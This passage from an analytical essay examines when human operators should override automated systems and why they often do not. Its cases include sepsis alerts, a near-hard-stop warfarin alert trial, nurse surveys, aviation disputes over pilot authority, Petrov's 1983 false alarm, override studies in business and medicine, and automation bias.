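A positive predictive value of about 20% means that about one in five flagged patients has sepsis, which can justify some responses but not others. If the protocol requires a nurse to check on each flagged patient, she makes four unnecessary visits to find one patient in serious danger, which is probably worth it. If it requires her to give fluids at once, four patients receive a treatment that they may not need and that could harm some of them. A blood test, as in Beebe's case, falls somewhere between the two.

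Some hospitals attach a milder instruction to the alert. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) studies children's emergency departments where the alert interrupts the nurse and prompts clinicians to call a "huddle", a short meeting about the patient. Wong and colleagues recommend huddles or a check by the bedside nurse to separate true alerts from false ones.

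But when nurses are busy, even checking an alert takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. He said hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. If his estimate is right, those alerts are about twice as reliable as the best result for Epic's new model, and he still finds them a burden. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who make the decisions, and that it continuously tests and monitors the tools.

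### Do patients benefit when staff respond quickly?

Sepsis alerts can reach staff well before they would otherwise have acted. Depending on the site, the typical correct alert from the second version of Epic's sepsis model came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a related blood test. Wong and colleagues did not test whether patients did better as a result.

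TREWS, a system that Johns Hopkins University developed with the company Bayesian Health, has better evidence behind it. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that researchers ran it for two years at five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, DC. It detected 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases and raised alerts on nearly 32,000 cases in all. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of these alerts and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated.

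When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner than when clinicians confirmed it later, dismissed it or ignored it. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but they did not randomly assign quick responses. Clinicians may have confirmed the obvious cases fastest and would have treated those quickly anyway, so the alert probably explains only part of the difference.

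Unlike the systems that Hart and Beebe described, TREWS shows clinicians which factors triggered the warning and lets them decide whether the patient has sepsis. The researchers thought this openness was one reason so many clinicians used it. So the best evidence here for acting quickly on alerts comes from a system whose alerts clinicians could dismiss.

CONCERN, a warning system from Columbia University, relies on nurses' judgement even more directly. It tracks how often nurses check a patient and what they write, because an uneasy nurse tends to check more often and leave notes such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that in initial results CONCERN warned of deterioration five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. In their opinion article *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason say that it also reduced deaths and shortened hospital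 stays.

Kaiser has estimated that its Advance Alert system, which analyses patients' data every hour, saves 500 lives a year, according to 404 Media's *nurses protest AI automation*. The estimate is the company's own, but saving even a fraction of that many lives would outweigh many wasted bedside visits.

Other alerts offer no clear benefit. In 2023, UC Davis began trying out the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, on its bone marrow transplant ward. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients before the device flagged them. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt it because it had no clear advantage over existing monitors. The hospital could compare the two because it had kept the old monitors running during the trial.

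### A randomised trial of a near-hard stop

Sepsis alerts prompt staff to act, whereas many prescription alerts are meant to stop them. In a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, published in 2010, a team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested how far such prescription alerts should go.

The alert concerned the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. Doctors ignore most warnings about drug combinations, often with good reason, but Strom called this one of the "very, very few" interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. That made the pair a good candidate for a hard stop.

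HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes how the alert worked. When a clinician ordered both drugs together, or one for a patient already taking the other, a window appeared with the message that the system could not process the order. If the antibiotic was meant to prevent a type of pneumonia that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, she could enter that reason herself and proceed. Without that approved reason, the alert was a hard stop, and she had to phone the pharmacist. The researchers called this design a "nearly hard stop".

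Strom's team randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, into two groups. One group got the new alert. The other got the hospitals' usual practice, a phone call from a pharmacist to the prescriber about the combination. The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
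| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within 10 minutes | 83 | 128 |

The near-hard stop was about four times as effective by this measure. But the measure counts it as a success both when a doctor reconsidered and when she gave up on a drug her patient needed.

The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it expected the alert to work so well that denying it to the other group would be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored the patients. In February 2007, after about six months, the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. The medical blogger doctorrw, who read the full paper, describes these delays in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010). One patient started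 the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infection specialists had recommended it, and another never started it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin.

The clinicians could override the block with a phone call to the pharmacist, which takes minutes, but the patients still went without the drug for days. A clinician who meets a block may put the problem aside and forget it, or assume that a colleague will deal with it, so the block can delay treatment for much longer than the override takes.

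Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine said none of the four patients was harmed, but Strom told the Wall Street Journal's health blog that the alert "actually hurt people", as Fierce Healthcare reported. The trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events" as the reason for stopping.

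The published paper is worded more cautiously than either of Penn's statements. Its conclusion refers to "clinically important treatment delays" in patients who needed the drugs immediately, and doctorrw notes that the study did not evaluate outcomes. The delays are well established and put the patients at risk, but there is no good evidence that they injured anyone.

We also can't tell from the trial whether the new alert did more harm than good, because the researchers did not measure how many serious bleeds it prevented. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of the 194 new alerts. If they had responded at the other group's rate, that number would have been about 26. The new alert therefore changed roughly 85 additional orders, while at least four patients went without treatment they needed. Taking the two drugs together does not always cause bleeding, either. As doctorrw points out,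 doctors can prescribe both if they test the patient's clotting often, which is easy in a hospital. Penn Medicine said that about 300 of its patients a year received both, sometimes for good reason.

A hard stop is easier to defend when no patient could need what it blocks. For example, the cancer drug vincristine is almost always fatal when injected into the spine, so a system that refuses orders to give it that way cannot delay anyone's proper treatment.

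### What have later studies of hard stops found?

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. Hard stops improved the process of care, such as whether staff ordered the right test, in 79% of studies, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The effect on patients' health is less clear from TechTarget's article. It first reports better outcomes in 88% of studies, but later says that only half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit. Individual studies reported fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

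Only four studies compared hard stops with soft ones. The hard stop worked better in three. In the fourth, where alerts reminded staff to renew orders for physically restraining patients, both kinds worked better than no alert, but neither worked better than the other. No study compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events. This is a serious gap, because a hard stop will nearly always look better if researchers count only how many orders it changed.

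Clinicians also found ways around hard stops, which could make the records less accurate. In one hospital, a form would not let doctors continue until they stated the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors avoided the form, and the information became no more complete. In another study, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the block. In a third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory notes. Acceptance was better where hospitals had involved staff in the design and responded quickly to their complaints, and one study attributed acceptance to the hard stops appearing only rarely.

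A more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that randomised trials supported only interruptive alerts, which a clinician has to deal with before continuing. These include soft stops, so the finding doesn't favour hard stops, and the review cites the Philadelphia delays as a warning about them. It also cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, though these figures don't measure how many overrides were mistakes.

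Hospitals may keep a poor alert because administrators and clinicians judge it differently. In the interviews reported in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety incident. Clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' health. An alert that fires correctly can therefore meet the administrators' standard even if every clinician dismisses it.

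### How common is it for nurses to be overruled?

The best-known figures come from National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US union of registered nurses, which surveyed more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024. Its questions covered several kinds of software, and most of the percentages apply only to nurses whose workplace used the kind in question:

- Half of the respondents said their employer used software to estimate how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need. Of these, 69% said that the estimates did not match their own assessments.
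- In facilities with devices that assess such things as pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% said they could not change the result.
- In facilities with scores that predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change the score.

The survey does not support Nogueira and Gleason's claim that most nurses in it could not override the algorithm, since 29% and 40% are both minorities, even within the groups that answered those questions.

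The percentages also may not hold for US nurses in general. The respondents were union members, according to National Nurses United's magazine, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. The union was campaigning against hospitals' use of AI and used the results to call for an immediate pause in introducing it. The results are still good evidence that the problem extends beyond a few wards.

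An earlier NNU survey of 1,042 nurses covered override more directly. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. About 16% of all nurses surveyed had therefore been prompted to make such choices and could not override the algorithm on their own.

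A nurse who disagrees with a patient's risk score but cannot change it may still be free to act on her own judgment and check him every half hour. She has less freedom if the software underestimates how much care her patients need, because the hospital may use that estimate to decide how many nurses to put on the shift. She can judge each patient correctly and still not have time to look after them all.

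## Who is right when the operator and the system disagree?

Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, had seen a catheter that his hospital's protocol did not account for. But sometimes the system is right, and the operator who overrules it is startled or has misread the situation. In aviation, pilots' associations want to protect pilots who are right to overrule the system, while defenders of hard limits want to stop those who are wrong.

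### The dispute over final authority

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) wants pilots to be able to override any system that can move the control surfaces or change the thrust. Its *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) says pilots should be able to undo an automatic change immediately if it is wrong or if safety requires it, and to disengage a malfunctioning system completely. Taking control should be simple and should not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The 737 MAX did not meet this standard because its stiff hand wheel took too much strength to turn. The Lufthansa aircraft did not meet it either, since its crew spent 55 minutes searching for a switch.

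*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association (ECA), extends the demand to AI. An AI system should offer the pilot options and show how confident it is in each. The pilot should also be able to override any automation that acts on the system's output. The two associations argue, in part, that as long as pilots are accountable for the outcome, they need a matching degree of control. This argument is about fairness, so it would hold even if pilots were usually wrong. Regulators could also satisfy it by no longer blaming pilots for what they cannot control. The associations object that shared authority would leave liability unclear, and that people might then act to avoid blame rather than seek the best outcome.

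Pilots acknowledge a difficulty in their own case. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of a flight, but also warns that dependence on automation erodes flying skills and decision-making. If so, pilots get less practice as automation improves, and may be less able to use an override when they need one.

Bernard Ziegler, a former fighter and test pilot who ran engineering at Airbus, held the opposite view. He said that autopilots handle an airliner's controls better than any pilot can, and that airline flying is not supposed to be an adventure. Inner Airmanship (2019) quotes a book on fly-by-wire aircraft in which he says an airline pilot's job "is to manage the systems."

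Aviation Today (1999) reported the disagreement between Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the US Air Line Pilots Association, and John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington. They disagreed most sharply about load factor, the force on the aircraft as a multiple of its normal weight. Airbus's software prevents the pilot from exceeding 2.5 g, although the structure should withstand about 3.8 g. Rogers wanted a button on the stick that would allow 3 g on the first press and 3.5 g on the second. He argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be free to risk damaging the aircraft.

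Lauber replied that pulling harder could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one. Few pilots experience anything close to 2.5 g in training, and Airbus had no data from which to write a procedure for the button. He also compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot can, but Rogers pointed out that pilots can switch anti-skid off. Airbus offered no equivalent to the single switch that gives the pilot direct control of Boeing's 777, or to the button on some regional jets that disables the device that pushes the nose down before a stall.

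Rogers's side and Lauber drew different lessons from a 1985 accident in which a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits and disconnected, and the aircraft rolled over and fell about six miles. The crew pulled out of the dive at 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. Rogers's side believed the crew survived because nothing stopped them from pulling that hard. Lauber said that an Airbus A340 would have descended much earlier to keep its speed, so the crew would never have needed 5 g.

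Lauber conceded that there were probably situations Airbus had not foreseen, but he argued that most fatal accidents involved either a loss of control or a sound aircraft flown into the ground, and that hard limits help with both. Airbus (2023) says that loss-of-control accidents are 89% less frequent for the latest generations of airliners with this kind of protection. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in many other ways, so the limits may not account for the whole difference. Airbus includes Boeing's 777 and 787 in this group, and their limits are soft, meaning that pilots can override them. The figure is good evidence for protecting pilots from stalls and steep banks, but it doesn't show that the protection has to be impossible to override.

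### What the operator may know

An operator can be right when a well-designed system is wrong if she knows a fact that nobody entered into it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such facts from a trial of a blood-pressure alert at 15 US clinics, where doctors who dismissed the alert had to give a reason. The software looked for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure and recommended a drug, with the order already filled in. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and put off another 14.6% until the next visit.

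Some doctors wrote that the patient had reacted badly to the recommended type of drug. The software was designed to suggest an alternative for patients with a recorded allergy to it, so in some of these cases the reaction was probably missing from the allergy list. Other doctors wrote that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure, or that the patient had refused treatment.

The operator may also have evidence from an independent measurement that a sensor is wrong or its reading misleading. One doctor measured the patient's blood pressure again and found it normal. Others reported good readings at home or "white coat syndrome", in which a patient's blood pressure rises because being in a clinic makes him anxious. The Lufthansa pilots checked their airspeed against the handbook.

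Software can also wrongly flag an action as a mistake when it has no information about the action's purpose. A doctor who wants a patient to take nine milligrams of the blood thinner warfarin may have to order tablets of several strengths. At two hospitals in Riyadh, this could set off several warnings that she had prescribed the same drug twice. In the blood-pressure trial, one doctor deliberately let a patient's pressure stay high.

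A doctor can give a reason for an override and still be wrong. In almost nine out of ten overrides, the doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, but they may not always have done so. Still, many of them clearly took the advice in some form. Doctors who saw the alerts acted in line with the recommendation for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% among doctors who did not see them. Blood pressure also improved more in patients whose doctors saw the alerts. Accepting the alert carried risks too. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently ordered a drug by mistake from within the alert. One was discovered when a patient noticed an unfamiliar drug on his list.

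### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", as he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false.

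The satellites detected infrared light from rocket exhaust. They viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the reflected sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite had probably lined up that night, and that high clouds had reflected sunlight into the sensor, making one cloud after another look like a launch. If this reconstruction is correct, the five warnings had a single cause, and the last four added almost no evidence beyond the first.

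Petrov had several reasons for doubt:

- He believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, and five missiles were far too few.
- He knew the system well. He helped to refine its software, and the Soviet Union had put it into service before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018).
- Another group of specialists who watched American missile forces told him they had registered nothing.
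- The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real launch could have done so under those conditions.

These reasons differ in strength. The other specialists gave him an independent measurement, though the rules required him to rely on the computer. His knowledge of the software was a reason to distrust any alarm from it, true or false. The argument based on the number of missiles depended on a guess about American strategy, and a planner who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack might have sent only a few. Ground-based radars could not quickly confirm or rule out an attack, because they detected warheads only after the warheads had risen above the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimated that the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites.

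Petrov put the odds at 50-50 and said he was never absolutely sure. He felt relief only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed. The base rate favored a false alarm. If the system raised one false alarm a year and a surprise attack was likely once in 30 years, an alarm would be about 30 times as likely to be false as true, before he considered any other evidence. But he had reason to fear that an attack was more likely than usual. The Los Angeles Times article *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) describes an exceptionally tense month, in which Soviet forces had shot down a passenger plane and Soviet leaders seem to have feared an American strike.

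The popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. The BBC says he broke his instructions by not passing the alert on, but also that he phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues thought the computer might already have sent the warnings to the General Staff. Several command centres stood between his bunker and any decision to launch, and the Soviet Union planned to retaliate only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. A confirmed alarm would probably have led at most to a preliminary order preparing Soviet forces. Petrov was therefore advising others that the alarm was false, and had no power to cancel a launch himself. His judgement was still brave, because he could not know what his superiors would have done if he had told them the alarm was real.

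Petrov thought his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. If so, the right answer depended on who was on duty that night. The Soviet Union apparently reduced that dependence the following year, when it began to use a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, because a cloud that reflected sunlight towards one satellite would not do so towards the other.

Petrov also had minutes to think. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) contrasts him with people who supervise systems that decide in milliseconds, and doubts that they could do what he did. The contrast is fair for a weapon that fires immediately, but less so for a hospital alert, which gives the nurse at least as much time as Petrov had.

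### What happens when researchers count overrides?

Petrov is famous because his judgement turned out well, so his case can't show how often such judgements are right. Businesses provide better evidence, because they make the same kind of decision thousands of times and can measure the results in money or time.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) reported a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could overrule the software's stock decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but increased profits on products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products. A likely explanation is that the software had little sales history for newer products, so merchants might have known something about demand that was not yet in the data, while they had little to add to the years of sales records for older products.

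*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern in forecasting at another large retailer. Managers improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when past data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they had the wrong incentives or were under pressure from other people in the business, which can lead even a manager with information the model lacks to enter a worse number.

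In warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells workers which box to use for an order and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. The study separated two causes. Sometimes workers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. At other times they departed from an instruction because it was complicated, for example by taking a larger box when everything would have fitted into the smaller one with careful packing.

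Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to allow for these departures and randomly assigned orders to the new or the original version. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Workers could still change boxes but had less reason to. The experiment suggests that some overrides are a sign of bad instructions, because a box that the algorithm calculates is big enough may take too long to pack.

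A company can also block only the overrides that look worst. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested this on 32,000 products in 12 countries, where staff could propose prices that differed from the algorithm's. They used a second algorithm to predict which proposals would do relatively badly and blocked some of those, which improved commercial results on average. This suggests that a company can sometimes predict which overrides will be bad and block those instead of forbidding them all. It doesn't show that human prices are worse in general, because the researchers didn't block the more promising proposals.

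Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions, and that most made overrides no better than random choices. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Experience doesn't correct the others, possibly because a judge never learns how a defendant she detained would have behaved if released. In laboratory experiments on pricing, participants tended to set prices too high, but repeated decisions with immediate feedback seemed to reduce the bias.

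None of these people had to decide in seconds, and their mistakes were unlikely to kill anyone. The studies are good evidence about when people know more than an algorithm, but weak evidence about how well they use that knowledge in an emergency.

### Are doctors right to dismiss drug alerts?

In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.4 million alerts at the two Riyadh hospitals between June 2015 and December 2017. Every alert was a soft stop, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. Two pharmacists then reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts against the patients' records and judged 79.5% of those overrides appropriate.

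| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Egg allergy | 64.2% | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Dose outside the usual range | 97.8% | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7% | 32 of 37 (86%) |
| Interaction between drugs | 97.3% | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Drug allergy | 91.3% | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 16 of 37 (43%) |

The pharmacists reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, although duplicate-drug warnings made up almost 80% of all alerts. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the share of appropriate overrides to about 87%. The remaining 13% would amount to more than half a million inappropriate overrides in two and a half years. This estimate is rough because it depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts. An inappropriate override also doesn't necessarily harm the patient.

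Allergy alerts deserve the most concern. They were under 1% of the total, but doctors who dismissed them were wrong much more often than those who dismissed other alerts, and a mistake could cause anything from hives to a fatal reaction. A doctor who has just clicked through dozens of duplicate warnings may dismiss an allergy warning the same way. The hospitals' records don't show what the doctors were thinking. Doctors gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and about two-thirds of the reasons they typed themselves were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

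The share of overrides that are correct varies by hospital as well as by type of alert. Alsaidan and colleagues cite a US hospital study in which doctors overrode about 73% of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts, and reviewers judged only 60% of those overrides appropriate. The override rate was lower than in Riyadh, but a larger share of the overrides were mistakes. A hospital therefore cannot tell from its override rate alone whether its doctors are careless or its alerts are poor.

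*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors at an emergency department in Seoul overrode 63.8% of about 103,000 alerts, which appeared beside the order without interrupting it. Junior doctors overrode 64.2% and senior faculty 55.9%, the reverse of what one would expect if experienced doctors simply ignored advice they did not need. Doctors also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the most severely ill patients (57.1%) than for the least ill (68.6%). But the study did not assess whether the overrides were right, and senior doctors may have prescribed different drugs or seen different patients.

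### Accidents in which the automatic response was right

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a turboprop airliner, was approaching Buffalo, New York, when a stall warning began to shake the pilots' control columns. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the aircraft was not yet close to stalling. The warning came earlier than usual because the crew had set a switch for icy conditions. The captain needed to lower the nose and apply full power, but he pulled back on the column, and the aircraft slowed further and stalled.

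A stick pusher, which pushes the column forward to lower the nose, then activated three times, and the captain pulled against it each time. The aircraft hit a house less than half a minute after the warning began, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The NTSB named the captain's inappropriate response to the stall warning as the probable cause.

The Lion Air pilots also pulled back while their control column shook and a machine pushed the nose down, and they were right to do so. The two emergencies may be hard to tell apart by feel, and a startled pilot may not check the airspeed and the aircraft's attitude, which distinguish them most reliably. The Colgan captain had no information that the stick pusher lacked, and he had little relevant practice. Airlines trained pilots to recover from expected stalls at the first sign, and Colgan had not let its crews practise with the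 stick pusher in a simulator.

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 followed contradictory instructions from an air traffic controller and an automated system. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, a system that exchanges data between aircraft and coordinates opposite manoeuvres. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

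The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction but followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended, and they collided about 35 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on board. The controller could not see either crew's TCAS commands. He also misinformed the Tupolev's crew about which direction the Boeing was coming from.

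Germany's BFU listed the crew's manoeuvre against the TCAS command as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late response. But it also blamed international rules and manuals that were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The crew had some reason to trust the controller, who could see the wider traffic. Their mistake was especially dangerous because TCAS depends on both crews obeying, and if one crew overrides its command, the other can cause a collision by following its own.

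The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had much longer to find their mistake. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened and failed to close. A control room light suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received an electrical signal to close. Cooling water escaped, and after about two minutes two emergency pumps automatically began to replace it.

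The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, and their training had taught the operators not to let the tank fill completely. They concluded that there was too much water, shut down one emergency cooling pump and reduced the flow from the other. But steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank while the reactor was running short of it. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The accident melted about half of the core and destroyed the reactor, though it released little radiation.

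The operators at Three Mile Island reduced emergency cooling because they misunderstood what a working level gauge measured in conditions they had not trained for. Falling pressure should have made them doubt their conclusion, but more than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and one operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it. Operators at an Ohio plant had also reduced emergency cooling after a valve stuck open in 1977. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had warned about this, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island.

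Sometimes neither side is simply right. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) attributes the crash partly to conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot. The co-pilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot adjusted the tail to climb. The autopilot was following a command that the pilots had given but did not want. Giving either the crew or the autopilot full control early would have been safer than letting them work against each other.

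### Which conditions favour the operator?

The best sign that the operator is right is that they have information the system lacks. The car-parts merchants beat the software on newer products but lost to it on old ones. Petrov could ask other specialists, and the Lufthansa crew could check their speed. The Colgan captain had no information that contradicted the stick pusher, and the Tupolev's crew had an instruction from someone with less information about the planned manoeuvres than TCAS had. An operator's confidence is a poor sign, since Petrov was right when he was only 50% sure and the operators at Three Mile Island persisted in a mistake for two hours.

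Time helps only if the operator uses it to look for evidence that could prove her wrong. She needs enough time to check a second instrument or ask a colleague, and a pilot near the ground may not have it. At Three Mile Island, extra time did not help until the operators reconsidered the valve. A person who arrives later may find it easier to look for such evidence because he has not yet settled on an explanation.

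An operator's practice has to match the situations in which she will override the system. The Colgan captain had thousands of hours of flying experience, but hardly any of it involved a stall. The Three Mile Island operators' training made matters worse, because it had taught them to watch the water level but had not prepared them for a leak at the top of the pressuriser. Feedback determines whether practice improves an operator's judgement. A truck driver whose automatic brakes come on for an overpass learns within seconds that the road was clear, but a doctor who dismisses an allergy alert may never hear that the patient became ill at home.

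These conclusions come from comparing very different jobs, and no single experiment appears to have varied all four conditions. Accident records also undercount correct overrides, because a driver who cancels a false stop and continues usually leaves no report, while investigators write hundreds of pages about a pilot who fought a correct stick pusher.

Even so, an employer should judge overrides separately for each type of alarm, rather than trust or distrust its staff in general. At the Riyadh hospitals, doctors were right in 95% of the egg allergy overrides that the pharmacists reviewed, but in only 43% of those for new drug allergies. A single rule for both would either block many correct decisions or allow many dangerous ones.

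## Why do workers who may override often not do so?

An operator can be free to override a system, and have good reason to, but still do what it recommends. Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in Sacramento, drew blood that she thought her patient did not need, partly because she feared discipline. Other operators trust the system, have stopped paying attention or have only seconds to look, so they never notice the error. Employers need to know which of these is happening, because a promise not to punish overrides will not help a worker who does not suspect a mistake.

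### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, called omission and commission in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A nurse makes an error of omission if she misses a deteriorating patient because no alert has sounded, and an error of commission if she gives an unsuitable treatment because an alert called for it.

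Expertise does not prevent these errors. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

Automation bias can grow as a system improves. If a system makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, an operator who checks every case makes 999 checks that change nothing for each mistake she catches, so she can reasonably direct some of that attention elsewhere. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that a long period without trouble produces "learned carelessness". A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias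 errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether they do so because they care how they look. Participants in the treatment group followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their score fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time. An employer who simply urges staff to trust the AI less could therefore make their decisions worse.

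Training may help people to avoid both errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a simulated task. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task. West Point teaches its students about AI and high-stakes decisions, but the comparison can't show that this teaching made the difference, because West Point also selects its students and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

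### Loss of awareness and skill

A person who only monitors a machine may not be ready when it fails. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver could have braked at any time, but he had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

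People can also lose skills when they get too little practice. Air France Flight 447 is a common example. In 2009, while the Airbus was over the Atlantic, ice on parts of it led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report a concern that automatic protection had made pilots too dependent on it, so they had little practice handling a stall themselves.

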